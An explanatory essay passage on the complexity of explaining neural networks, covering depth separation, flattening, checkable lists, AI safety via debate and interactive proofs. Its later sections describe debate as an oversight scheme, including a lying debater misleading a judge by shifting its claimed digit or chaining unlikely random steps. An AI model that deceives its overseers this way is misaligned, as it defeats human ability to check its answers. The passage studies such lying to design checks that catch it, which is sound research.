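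Several groups have found that their extracted rules were more accurate on new cases than the original network. This helps a bank that wants an accurate, readable way to assess loans, and Zhou argues that such a user should ignore fidelity. But an inspector who wants to know why the network refused a loan needs fidelity, because the improved rules do not describe how the network decides. A short, accurate list of rules may be a different and simpler classifier for the same task, so its accuracy is not evidence that someone has flattened the network.

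### Reasons for a single decision

Someone who has been refused a loan needs the reason for that refusal, not an account of every decision the classifier could make. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a journal that uses a classifier to screen submissions. The editor might say that the journal rejected a paper because it had more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points. Such a set of facts is a sufficient reason if the decision stays the same however the other facts change.

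A sufficient reason never needs more than n facts for a classifier with n inputs, because all the facts together always determine the decision. For the bank's neuron, any 16 favourable facts are enough to explain an approval, and any 16 unfavourable ones are enough to explain a refusal. Every applicant can therefore be given a short reason, even though the full rule list has 300 million entries. Parity needs the longest reason possible, since it has to include all 32 bits.

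Shi and colleagues found a much shorter reason for one of the digit networks. For a particular image of a 0, the network answers 0 as long as three white pixels stay white, whatever happens to the other 253. They then filled in the other pixels to make the image look like a 1, and the network still answered 0.

The reason is short, exact and easy to read, and it also shows that the network recognises a 0 very differently from a person. The network learned which pixels separate the two digits in its training images and did not need to learn what a 0 looks like. An explanation of a single decision can therefore reveal a bad judgment without anyone reading the whole classifier.

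### Knowing that a reason is sufficient

The three pixels are a sufficient reason only if the network gives the same answer for all 2^253 ways of filling in the other pixels. A person can read the three pixels quickly but cannot check every case. Shi and colleagues could verify the claim because they had already converted the network into a diagram.

Barceló and colleagues worked out how hard several such questions are for different kinds of classifier with yes-or-no inputs:

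| Question about a decision | Decision trees and diagrams | One neuron | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are these facts sufficient? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | co-NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k facts? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can changing at most k facts reverse it? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |

No path in these diagrams tests the same input twice. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. For co-NP-complete problems, a "no" answer has a quick check, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than both.

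A single neuron's decision is easy to explain because we can rank the facts by how strongly each supports it. If some set of k facts is sufficient for the decision, so are the k most supportive facts. So the bank's neuron is one of the easiest classifiers to explain one decision at a time, even though it takes so many flat rules to write out.

Checking whether a reason is sufficient is harder for networks because ReLU neurons can act as AND, OR and NOT gates, so a network can compute any logical formula. Suppose such a network outputs 0 for some input, and we ask whether the output would still be 0 if we kept none of the facts about that input. This is the same as asking whether the formula is false for every input, which is a standard co-NP-complete problem. A single counterexample can show that a proposed reason is not sufficient, and anyone can check it by running the network, but there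 may be no comparably short proof that a reason is sufficient.

To find the smallest reason, we have to search through sets of facts as well as check whether each set is sufficient, and this search is hard even for decision trees. It is much easier to find a reason from which no single fact can be removed. We start with all n facts and try leaving out each one in turn, dropping it for good if the rest are still sufficient. A different reason may have fewer facts, but a person can still read this one. The procedure takes n checks, so it is fast for trees, where each check takes polynomial time, but for networks each check is a co-NP-complete problem.

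An extracted rule such as "if these facts hold, the answer is no" is true of a network only if those facts guarantee that the network answers no. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) showed that checking such rules is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks and for networks of threshold gates. The result also covers rules that count, like the bank's. Letting rules count can shorten a list by a factor of millions, but checking a rule against the network remains intractable in the worst case.

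Wurm's argument also shows why a false rule about a ReLU network is easy to expose once we know which neurons are on for a counterexample. The network is linear for any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, so a computer can check in polynomial time whether that pattern has a counterexample. But we don't know the right pattern in advance, and 100 neurons have up to 2^100 patterns. To prove that the rule is true, we have to exclude a counterexample in every one of them.

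A list of rules also has to be complete and free of contradictions. Wurm proved that checking either property is co-NP-hard when the rules can freely combine linear conditions on the inputs. This difficulty comes from the rules themselves, so it would remain even without the network.

All these results concern the worst case, so a particular trained network need not be hard to explain, and the digit networks were not. Barceló and colleagues say that their analysis might not reflect difficulty in practice, and they do not claim that computational complexity is the right measure of how interpretable a classifier is to people. A person could also let a computer do the checking and just read the result, but would then have to trust the checker.

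This hardness has little to do with depth. Barceló and colleagues note that all their lower bounds for networks hold even with a small, fixed number of layers. Cutting a network from 100 layers to five might therefore leave its decisions just as hard to explain in the worst case.

Finding any effect of depth required a finer measure. It keeps the number of facts we may change small and fixed, and tracks how the difficulty grows with the size of the network. By this measure, finding a small change that reverses a decision is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six, provided the weights do not have too many digits. The proof assumes that certain problems defined by majority circuits become strictly harder as the circuits get deeper. Most specialists would probably accept this assumption, but it is itself a belief about the power of depth. The theorem extends that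 belief from computing a judgment to explaining it, and gives no independent reason to hold it.

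## The view that trained networks stay close to shallow ones

Depth separation theorems show that a small deep network can compute certain functions that would require an exponentially larger shallow network, but they don't show that training would ever find the deep network. Training usually starts from random weights and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If gradient descent cannot learn these functions, the exponential increase in size from flattening is irrelevant to trained networks. Theorists have proved that gradient descent fails on one family of such functions and conjectured that it fails much more widely.

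### Fractals that a deep network can compute but not learn

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, studied the problem of deciding whether a point lies inside a fractal. Their simplest example is the Cantor set, which is built by removing the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. After n rounds, 2^n intervals remain. Positive examples come from these intervals and negative examples from the gaps.

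Depth suits this problem because the fractal repeats itself. A network can fold one half onto the other, much as the tent map does, and then process both at once. Each round of folding takes two layers of ten neurons, so 20 rounds take 400 neurons. A network with one hidden layer needs more than a million neurons, because its output must have a separate straight piece for each of the 1,048,576 intervals.

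How well a shallower network can do depends on where the negative examples lie. Suppose there are five rounds and half of the examples are positive. If the negative examples are spread evenly over the gaps from all five rounds, a network that reproduces only the first three rounds is right on 80% of examples. If they all lie in the smallest gaps, the same network is right on only 50%, no better than guessing.

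Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that this also determines whether a deep network can start learning. Their bound depends on a margin, which is the accuracy a network would have if it reproduced only the first n′ rounds, minus one half. Here n′ must be at least a multiple of the logarithm of the network's size. With high probability over the random starting weights, every entry of the gradient is at most five times this margin. When all the negative examples lie in the smallest gaps, the margin and the gradient are both zero, so training never begins.

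The intervals left after n′ rounds have a total length of only (2/3)^n′. A network with random weights bends its output in relatively few places, so for large n′ probably none of these bends falls inside a remaining interval, and the output is a straight line on each one. The positive and negative examples inside an interval have the same average position, so no small change to the line's height or slope favours one class over the other.

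For a network of depth 5 and width 100, the theorem guarantees this with 99% probability only when n′ is at least 42. At n′ = 42, the intervals are about 10^−20 wide, too narrow for ordinary 64-bit numbers to resolve over most of the range. The experiments are more informative because they used fractals with only five rounds.

In the main experiment, networks of various sizes learned a two-dimensional Cantor set from 50,000 examples over a million training steps. With negative examples spread evenly over the rounds, deeper networks did better and used their weights more efficiently, and a wide enough network of depth 5 made almost no errors. As Malach and Shalev-Shwartz moved the negative examples into the smaller gaps, the accuracy of the best depth-5 network fell sharply. But on the Sierpinski triangle, wide networks learned equally well in every case. The triangle has only 3^5 = 243 pieces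 after five rounds, compared with 1,024 for the two-dimensional Cantor set, so it may have been too easy.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured that the pattern is general. Suppose a deep network can classify some set of examples perfectly, but the error of shallower networks gets exponentially close to one half as their depth falls. Under the conjecture, gradient-based training of the deep network will fail with high probability. They note that on real data, deeper networks usually do better but shallower ones still do well, as we would expect if the conjecture were true.

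### A general theorem about gradient descent

*The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) proved part of the conjecture. It showed that gradient descent can't train a deep network to compute a function unless some network with two hidden layers can at least weakly approximate it. Weak approximation means beating a trivial predictor by a margin that shrinks no faster than a polynomial. Gradient descent therefore can't learn Telgarsky's sawtooth wave, even in a network deep enough to compute it.

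The proof is based on how the network's output responds to a small change in one weight. Near a standard random starting point, this response is a gently varying function of the input, and networks with two hidden layers can approximate such functions. If no such network correlates with the target, neither does the response. The gradient is then almost zero and stays that way for polynomially many steps.

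The theorem assumes exact gradients, averaged over all possible inputs. Malach and colleagues point out that extending it to gradients from individual examples would be much harder, because training on one example at a time can imitate any efficient learning algorithm. The theorem also treats the number of input variables as fixed, and the width of the approximating two-layer network can grow exponentially with that number. It therefore doesn't guarantee a shallow network of practical size for a judgment with hundreds of input variables.

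Even the full conjecture would imply only that shallow networks do somewhat better than chance on whatever deep networks learn. A shallow classifier that is right 51% of the time could meet that condition, but it would not be an adequate flattened version of a network that is right 99% of the time. An accurate flattened version could still need to be very large.

### Fast oscillation and gentle functions

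The argument that trained networks can be flattened without a large increase in size is stronger when it is based on the shape of the hard functions. The functions used by Eldan and Shamir and by Daniely become steeper as the number of inputs grows, and Safran and colleagues cited evidence in 2019 that gradient methods have trouble learning functions that oscillate too fast. The feature that makes these functions hard to flatten may therefore also keep networks from learning them.

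At a fixed accuracy, by contrast, one hidden layer can approximate gently varying functions of distance with a width polynomial in the number of input variables. The same holds for all gently varying functions if the inputs are spread evenly over a cube. Some powers of the distance, such as ‖x‖² or ‖x‖⁴, are easier still, because the width is also polynomial in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. In the networks that Daniel Hsu and co-authors used for evenly spread inputs, the hidden neurons can be random, with only the output weights fitted to the target.

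If trained networks mostly compute gently varying functions, these are good reasons to expect that fairly small shallow networks can replace them. But real inputs, such as photographs or loan applications, are far from evenly spread, and the 2024 separation by Safran and colleagues shows that flattening a gently varying function can require a very large shallow network when its inputs form separate clusters. Nobody has shown that gradient descent can learn that function.

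### Learned functions that shallow networks cannot match

Other researchers looked for functions that deeper networks learn in training but shallow networks cannot match. Safran and Lee (2021), in *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, proved the first such result, for deciding whether a point lies inside a ball. Their network has one hidden layer of fixed random neurons. Gradient descent adjusts only the output weights, and the network then clips the weighted sum to between 0 and 1. This clipping is a second nonlinear step. Because of it, the sum only has to be at least 1 inside the ball and at most 0 outside.

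This network learns to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. Without the clipping, no algorithm can get the network's mean squared error below about 1/d⁴ for d inputs in less than exponential time. Safran and Lee also showed that, for a second, bounded set of inputs, gradient descent on the network without clipping cannot reduce the error below some constant in reasonable time.

The hidden layer in that proof learns nothing, which makes the result a little artificial. In *Depth Separation with Multilayer Mean-Field Networks*, Ren, Zhou and Ge (2023) trained both layers to fit the cone max(0, 1 − ‖x‖). If the first layer's neurons point in all directions equally, their weighted average is a multiple of the distance ‖x‖, and a single neuron in the next layer can turn that into the cone. They proved that gradient descent keeps this average close to a multiple of ‖x‖ while it adjusts the second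 layer, and reaches any accuracy with polynomially many neurons. However, they designed the network for this target, with only one number passing from the first layer to the second.

Both results show that gradient descent can learn a function to an accuracy that no shallow network of polynomial width can reach. But they rule out shallow networks only when the required error is very small. With 100 inputs, and ignoring constants, it must be below one part in a hundred million for the ball and one part in a trillion for the cone. Neither result contradicts the conjecture, which concerns functions that shallow networks can barely approximate.

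Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues (2024), in *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, compared how many examples two learners need, one with a single hidden layer and the other with two. Both can use any number of neurons, and both look for the smallest weights that fit the data. For some functions of 2d inputs, the learner with two hidden layers needs polynomially many examples, while the other needs exponentially many to get below a constant error. Whenever polynomially many examples are enough for the learner with one hidden layer, polynomially many are also enough for the learner with two.

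The shallow learner fails because it can fit the examples with much smaller weights than the true function requires, so it selects a function that matches the data but is wrong elsewhere. The obvious way to flatten a network is to train a shallow one on its outputs, and for these functions that would take exponentially many examples. However, Parkinson and colleagues assume that each learner finds the fit with the smallest weights and do not prove that gradient descent would.

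### Learning one step at a time

All of these results compare one hidden layer with two. In July 2026, Ren, Wang and Lee published *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, which gives the first result of this kind that separates any fixed depth from a depth that grows with the input.

Their inputs are d numbers, each +1 or −1. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products, such as x₁x₂ or x₁x₂x₃x₄. The staircase condition requires that every large product in the sum can be made by multiplying a few smaller products from the sum, or single inputs. For example, x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ satisfies the condition if each step may multiply two factors, because x₁x₂x₃ is x₁x₂ times x₃. A function that consists only of a product of 100 inputs does not satisfy it.

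The functions in the separation, which Ren and colleagues call deep quadratic functions, pair up the inputs, then pair up the resulting products, and so on. With eight inputs, one such function is

f(x) = (1/√3) · [(x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈)/2 + (x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈)/√2 + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈].

The weights give the pairs, the fours and the product of all eight equal shares of the function's total squared size.

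A deep network can learn this one layer at a time. The first layer tests every product of two inputs and keeps those that correlate with the target. The next layer tests products of the ones kept, and so on. With 1,024 inputs, each layer has about two million products to test, whereas an unguided search would have to test 2^1024. If the sum contained only the product of all the inputs, no product in the first layer would correlate with the target, and learning would stop.

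A network of fixed depth and polynomial width has a root-mean-square error of at least 1/4, compared with 1 for always answering 0. The proof shows that such a network is close to a polynomial of low degree, so it misses the large products. The argument requires smooth neurons and a limit on how much each layer's weights can stretch a vector. This limit is so strict that, with three hidden layers, it allows stretching by a factor of two only when there are more than 2^24,576 inputs.

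Without those conditions, a flat network can compute these functions with relatively few neurons. Each product of k inputs is a parity, which one hidden layer of k threshold neurons can compute. Computing all the products takes d neurons for each of the log₂ d levels, or 10,240 neurons for 1,024 inputs. A tree of 1,023 multiplications needs only a few times fewer.

This result therefore does not refute the conjecture either. A shallow network that obeys the conditions can still compute the pairs, which make up a tenth of the function's squared size for 1,024 inputs, so it beats the trivial answer. The deep network has to learn these pairs first, so the same feature that makes the function learnable also lets a shallow network approximate part of it.

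The training method is also unusual, because it sets one weight at a time, layer by layer, in a network whose layers multiply their inputs directly. The number of examples it needs is polynomial, but for 1,024 inputs the theorem's formula gives more than 10^34 per layer, ignoring constants. Ren and colleagues name ordinary end-to-end training as an important next step.

### Functions built from small parts

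Tomaso Poggio and co-authors argued in 2017 that deep networks work well because useful functions are compositions of parts that each have few inputs. This property, later called compositional sparsity, would mean that a flattened network needs many more neurons. Suppose a function of 32 variables is a tree of two-input parts, each with two continuous derivatives. For an error of 0.1, and ignoring constants, their bounds give 310 neurons for a deep network with the same tree structure and 10^16 for a network with one hidden layer.

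But the second figure is for the hardest smooth functions of 32 variables, and a particular composition may be far easier. For example, the sum of 32 numbers is a tree of two-input parts, but a single layer can compute it. The property is also very common, since any function with a small circuit of two-input gates has it, including functions that gradient descent cannot learn. For a composition to be learnable in the way Ren and colleagues describe, its intermediate results must also be detectable in the final answer, so that training can find them one at a time.

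### Shallow students of deep teachers

The most direct test of this view is to try to flatten a trained network. Jimmy Ba and Rich Caruana did this in 2014 with networks that recognise speech sounds. A network with one hidden layer of 8,000 neurons got about 23% of the sounds wrong when trained on the original labels. When trained to copy the outputs of a group of deep networks, it got less than 22% wrong, about the same as a network with three hidden layers and a similar number of weights. The shallow network could therefore represent a better function than training on the original labels had found.

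In 2017, Gregor Urban, Caruana and co-authors tried the same approach on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, and it failed. Their best teachers were convolutional networks, whose layers apply the same small pattern detectors across the whole image. Students with a similar number of weights needed several convolutional layers to come close to the teachers, though fewer than the teachers had.

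These experiments suggest that learned functions often need fewer layers than the networks that learned them, but not always as few as one. They don't show whether removing more layers would require exponentially larger networks, because the students were limited in size and training might have missed weights that would have worked. The successful speech student was also no easier to interpret, since each of its 8,000 neurons took a weighted sum of many inputs.

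### How language models use their layers

Researchers studying large language models have measured what the layers do, rather than trying to remove nearly all of them. The model keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, for each token (a word or part of a word). Each layer takes this list as input and adds its output to it. A layer might combine the results of earlier layers into something new, or it might only adjust the prediction of the next token.

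Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, using ten school-level maths problems. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half often changed these outputs substantially, while skipping one in the second half changed them little but still affected the next-token prediction. When they skipped layers only for earlier tokens, the second half had almost no effect on later tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top. The second half therefore seems mostly to refine the current prediction rather than compute results for later use.

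Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, describe a similar process in several open-weight models. The top guesses in early layers are mostly common tokens, and later layers replace them with tokens that fit the context. They also found that when a factual answer has several tokens, the first token requires more layers than the rest, so the depth a model uses varies from token to token.

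Csordás and colleagues then tested whether models use more layers on harder problems. They calculated the average position of the layers that influenced later tokens, using 20 competition maths problems at each difficulty level and 20 multi-step factual questions for each number of steps. The average did not rise with difficulty or number of steps. They also fitted linear maps from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to each layer of the separately trained 14B model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar work over more layers.

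If the layers in the second half barely use each other's results, they could run side by side as one wide layer with no extra neurons, which would flatten Llama's 80 layers to about 41. Csordás and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models still performed well when researchers skipped, swapped or parallelised layers, except on mathematical tasks. But 41 layers is still deep, and these measurements give little reason to think that the first 40 could shrink to two or three. Even the smaller Qwen model has 28 layers. Depth also seems useful in practice, since across 132 language models, deeper ones scored better even after allowing for other differences in scale.

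The pattern may also come from how these models are trained. Csordás and colleagues trained 244-million-parameter networks from scratch on maths problems, and these did use more layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger when the networks did not have to predict the text of the question, which is often unpredictable. Fine-tuning a Llama model on the same kind of problem mostly did not produce this effect. The evidence comes from only four examples, but it suggests that training affects how much of its depth a model uses, so later models trained differently may be harder to flatten than Llama 3.1.

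## The view that a checkable list need not be shallow

A learned judgment might need every layer of its network and still be checkable one step at a time, because a list of steps can be as deep as the network. The theorems about flattening apply to lists in which every rule uses only the raw inputs. If a step can use the results of earlier steps, the list needs only one line per gate, however many levels the circuit has.

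### A value for every gate

We can write a checkable list by running the circuit on an input and recording the value of every gate. Each line is a claim about three values, the gate's two inputs and its output. For the parity of 32 bits, the list has 31 lines, whereas a flat list needs about two billion rules.

A reader can check the lines in any order, or give one each to 31 people, because every value a line mentions is already on the page. If the final answer is wrong, at least one line must be false. The first gate with a wrong value, counting up from the inputs, receives two correct values, so its line is false and whoever checks it will notice.

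Theorists have used this idea since the 1960s. Tseitin (1968), in *On the complexity of proof in prepositional calculus*, allowed logical proofs to introduce new variables for intermediate results. This gave a way around lower bounds he had proved on proof length for some graph problems. Donald Knuth, in *The Art of Computer Programming*, compares the new variables to lemmas in a proof, or to results that a program stores for reuse.

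Cook did the same for any computer program in his 1971 paper *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures*. He modelled the computer as a Turing machine, which reads and writes one square of a long tape at a time. His variables record the symbol in each square at each step, the machine's internal state, and the square it is reading. Short conditions require each step to follow from the one before. With two symbols, a run of 1,000 steps takes about three million variables, and the number grows only as the square of the running time.

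Cook wanted to show that it is hard to decide whether any values satisfy such a list of conditions. The difficulty lies in finding the values. If we know the input and the machine makes no guesses, each step determines the next, and checking a completed list is routine.

Depth separation theorems concern functions that have small deep circuits but need much larger shallow ones. Each of these functions can therefore be written as a short checkable list, with one line for each step of the deep circuit. The sawtooth made by composing 20 tent maps takes 20 lines, one per map, and the product of 32 numbers takes 31, one per multiplication.

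### Why this contradicts no separation theorem

The check is a very shallow computation. A line such as "y is the parity of a and b" rules out four of the eight possible combinations of three bits, and each combination can be ruled out by one clause, which is an OR of three bits. For 32 bits, 30 of the lines take four clauses each. The last takes two because it only requires its two inputs to differ. The whole check is therefore a two-level circuit, an AND of 122 clauses, whereas a two-level circuit that computes the parity of 32 bits needs two billion clauses.

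The two facts are consistent because the circuit with 122 clauses checks a computation of parity rather than performing it. Its 62 inputs are the 32 bits and the 30 intermediate values, and it outputs 1 only if the parity is odd and all 30 values are right. The five-level tree has already computed the intermediate values, so the circuit does not have to.

The proof of the lower bound stops working once intermediate values are written beside the input. It relies on the fact that flipping any bit changes the parity, so every clause in a flat list must mention all 32 bits. If we take an input with an even number of ones, write its intermediate values beside it, and flip one bit without updating them, the result must still be rejected because the written values are out of date. The clause that rejected the original can also reject the result, so it doesn't need to mention the flipped bit.

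Emdin, Kulikov and colleagues (2022), in *CNF Encodings of Parity*, studied how much each intermediate value is worth. The standard construction splits the bits into blocks and writes down a running parity after each block except the last. For 32 bits and equal blocks, it gives these totals:

| Intermediate values | Clauses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,147,483,648 |
| 1 | 131,072 |
| 3 | 1,536 |
| 7 | 224 |
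| 15 | 120 |

Adding a single intermediate value, the parity of the first 16 bits, makes the list about 16,000 times shorter. Emdin and colleagues proved that this construction is close to the best possible. With s intermediate values and n bits, the number of clauses must be at least proportional to ((s+1)/n)·2^(n/(s+1)). However many intermediate values we add, the list must have at least 3n − 9 clauses, which is 87 for 32 bits.

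If nobody supplies the intermediate values, the circuit has to try every combination, as in Valiant's method, so s values lead to 2^s branches. For a million bits and 999 values, that is about 10^300 branches and 10^304 clauses, roughly the size of the best three-level circuit for parity. In this case, flattening makes the circuit exponentially larger because it has to guess intermediate results that a deeper circuit would have computed.

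Having the values doesn't reduce the total work. Emdin and colleagues cite Hiroki Morizumi's result that computing the parity of n bits without XOR gates still takes a minimum of 3(n−1) two-input gates when the circuit can use extra values supplied by someone else. Checking every line is therefore about as much work as computing the answer from scratch, though many people can share the checking.

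A large network does far too much arithmetic for a person to check line by line. Llama 3.1 70B has about 70 billion weights and does roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token it produces. Checking one operation a second, eight hours a day, one person would need more than 13,000 years to check the arithmetic behind a single token. A gate-by-gate list is useful at this scale only if the reader can safely skip nearly all of it.

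### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to do this. Two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

The complete case for an answer is a tree of points, counterpoints and replies, which may be far too large to read. A debate follows only one path through the tree, but if both debaters choose their moves well, that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, one game between strong Go players is evidence about who is better, even to a novice who can only count the final score.

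Each added turn lets a debate settle a harder class of questions. Irving and colleagues modeled the human judge as a polynomial-time algorithm. After one statement, such a judge can settle any problem in NP, where a right answer has a proof that is quick to check. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time.

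Barceló and colleagues showed that it is very hard in the worst case to decide whether a network's decision has a sufficient reason with at most k facts. This question fits a debate with two turns. One debater names the k facts, and the other tries to fill in the remaining facts so that the network changes its answer. The judge then runs the network once on that case. In the example of the three white pixels, this single run replaces a search through up to 2^253 images, provided that the second debater would find a counterexample if one existed.

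Longer debates can settle questions for which nobody could write out all the steps. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes up to a large number. If that number is 2^64, a full list would have about 18 billion billion lines. The debaters instead halve the range each round, as they halved the 32 bits in the parity debate, and after 64 rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge tests for primality.

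The same method works for a long calculation in which each step depends on the last. The debater states the result after half the steps, the opponent chooses the half that contains an error, and they repeat this on that half. About 40 rounds are enough for a computation a trillion levels deep. But Irving and colleagues point out that this fails if the steps involve chance, because a dishonest debater could choose random events that are each plausible but together lead to an extremely unlikely result.

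"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. With six non-blank pixels chosen at random, it identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

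The liar in these games had to commit to one false digit at the start. Without that rule, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the games with six pixels, because the liar could change its claim to suit the pixels revealed so far. The debaters were search programs that could test their moves on the judge, and they couldn't misreport a pixel. The games therefore test, under fairly favourable conditions, how much a judge can learn from well-chosen fragments.

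### Two ways to debate a circuit

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a debate the judge has to read. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function as the smallest number of bits, counting both the input and the debate, that the judge can read and still always let the honest side win, whatever the other side does. They give two methods for a function with a known circuit.

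In the first method, the debaters work down the circuit from the output. The proof is for two-input gates in alternating levels of AND and OR, with an AND at the top. Suppose debater 0 argues that the output is 0 and debater 1 argues that it is 1. If an AND gate outputs 0, at least one of its inputs must be 0, so debater 0 points to such an input. That input comes from an OR gate. If the OR gate outputs 1, at least one of its inputs must be 1, so debater 1 points to such an input. They continue until they reach an input bit of the circuit, which the judge looks up. If it is 0, debater 0 wins.

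The debater who is right can always win. Suppose the true output is 0. At each AND gate with the value 0, debater 0 can move to an input that is 0. At each OR gate with the value 0, both inputs are 0, so debater 1 must move to a 0. The debate therefore ends at a 0. If the true output is 1, the same argument works for debater 1.

For example, "(a or b) and (not a or not b)" is a two-level circuit for the parity of two bits. If both bits are 1, the parity is even and the output is 0. Debater 0 points to "(not a or not b)". Debater 1 has to choose one of its two parts, say "not a". The judge sees that a is 1 and rules for debater 0. The judge has read three bits, one for each debater's choice and one from the input.

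In general, the judge reads at most depth + 1 bits. The AND/OR circuit for the parity of 32 bits has ten levels, so 11 bits are enough. But when a circuit is very deep without being very large, this method makes the judge read much more than necessary.

The second method, cross-examination, uses the gate-by-gate list. Debater 0 writes down a value for every gate. Debater 1 then points to one gate, either because its value does not follow from its inputs or because it is the output gate and its written value is 1. The judge reads that gate's number, its written value and the values of its two inputs, and checks whether the objection holds. If the true output is 0 and debater 0 writes the true values, no objection can succeed. If the true output is 1, debater 0 must either write 1 at the output gate or write a value somewhere that does not follow from its gate's inputs, and debater 1 can point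 to that gate.

It takes log₂(size) bits to identify a gate, so the judge reads at most log₂(size) + 3 bits. For the tree of 31 XOR gates, that is 5 + 3 = 8 bits. For a circuit with 2^50 gates, it is 53 bits, regardless of depth. Going down the circuit would take up to 101 bits if it had 100 levels and 1,000,001 bits if it had a million.

The descent never saves much reading, even for the shallowest circuits. With two-input gates, d levels leading to one output can contain at most 2^d − 1 gates, so a circuit with 2^50 gates has at least 51 levels and the descent takes at least 52 bits. The descent does save writing, because the debaters write only one bit per level. In cross-examination, debater 0 has to write all 2^50 values, even though the judge reads only three.

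Debate can make even a flat list manageable. Suppose debater 1 claims that 32 bits have odd parity and names one of the list's two billion rules as the match, which takes 31 bits. Debater 0 names a false condition in that rule, which takes five bits, and the judge looks up one input bit. The total is 37 bits, compared with eight for the tree. Each extra bit the judge reads doubles the number of rules or gates the judge can handle, so the reading grows only linearly as the list grows exponentially.

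### How little a judge can read

Brown-Cohen and colleagues then proved a much more general result. If a polynomial-length debate can decide a problem with a polynomial-time judge, then one can also decide it with a judge who reads only on the order of log n bits, where n is the length of the input. These problems make up the class PSPACE/poly, which extends PSPACE by letting the judge use a polynomial amount of advice that depends only on n.

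The proof applies cross-examination to the judge's calculation. It starts with an ordinary debate, in which the judge might have to read everything and do a long calculation to reach a verdict. Debater 0 now also writes out that calculation, gate by gate, and debater 1 points to a gate that is wrong. A new judge checks only that gate. If the original judge's calculation has m gates, the new judge reads log₂(m) + 3 bits, which is O(log n) because m is polynomial in n.

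The converse is simpler. A judge who reads a·log₂ n bits, choosing each one based on the earlier ones, could read from fewer than n^a different positions. A table of polynomial length can therefore describe everything the judge might do, and the debaters can skip any round the judge never reads.

For an input of a million bits, the judge must read at least 20 bits if the function depends on all of them, because a judge who read fewer would never read some of the input bits, however the debate went. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also say that about 20 bits are enough, however complex the problem is, but the theorem allows a multiple of that. If the original judge's calculation had n³ gates, where n is the number of input bits, the new judge would read 63 bits. Letting the judge make random choices hardly lowers the minimum, since the judge must still read at least log₂ n − 3 bits to be right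 two-thirds of the time.

Nobody has proved that any problem in NP needs many more bits than the minimum. If a problem needed log₂ n + 6 bits, or about 26 for a million-bit input, every circuit for it would need at least 8n gates. The best known lower bound for any explicit function is about 5n gates, so proving that a problem in NP needs that many bits would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

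### Checking without an opponent

Debate needs a second system that can and will expose errors. An interactive proof has only one untrusted party, the prover, and the checker catches false claims by sending it random challenges. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017; the full version of a 2008 paper) showed how to do this for deep circuits with a prover that needs only polynomially more time than running the circuit takes.

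They treat the circuit as layers of additions and multiplications in a finite field, a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. For each layer, a low-degree polynomial passes through all the gate values. If a layer has two gates, with values 3 and 5 at positions 0 and 1, the polynomial is 3 + 2x. If the prover falsely claims the values are 3 and 6, its polynomial is 3 + 3x, which agrees with the true one only at x = 0. Asking about a random point will therefore almost certainly expose the lie, even in a layer with a million gates and a single wrong value.

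The proof starts from the claimed output and works down to the inputs:

1. The prover claims a value for the current layer's polynomial at some point. That value is a weighted sum of the layer's gate values, each of which is the sum or product of two values from the layer below.
2. The checker tests this sum one variable at a time. The prover states how the total depends on the first variable, as a short polynomial. The checker confirms that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total, replaces the variable with a random number, and moves on to the next.
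3. This leaves claims about two points on the polynomial for the layer below. Another random question combines them into a claim about one point.
4. The procedure repeats for each layer. At the bottom, the polynomial passes through the inputs, so the checker can calculate its value directly.

A false claim about one layer leads to a false claim about the next unless the random numbers happen to be points where two different polynomials agree. A false claim about the output therefore almost always leads to a false claim about the inputs, which the checker detects. This holds however much computing power a dishonest prover has. The theorem guarantees only that the checker accepts a false claim at most half the time, but 20 independent runs reduce that bound to less than one in a million.

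The checker's work grows roughly in proportion to depth, not exponentially. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes this work as linear in the depth and the input length and logarithmic in the circuit's size. *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013) gives it as about n + d·log S for n inputs, d levels and S gates, leaving out some smaller factors. For a million inputs and 2^50 gates, checking takes about a million operations with 100 levels and 51 million with a million levels, while running the circuit takes 2^50.

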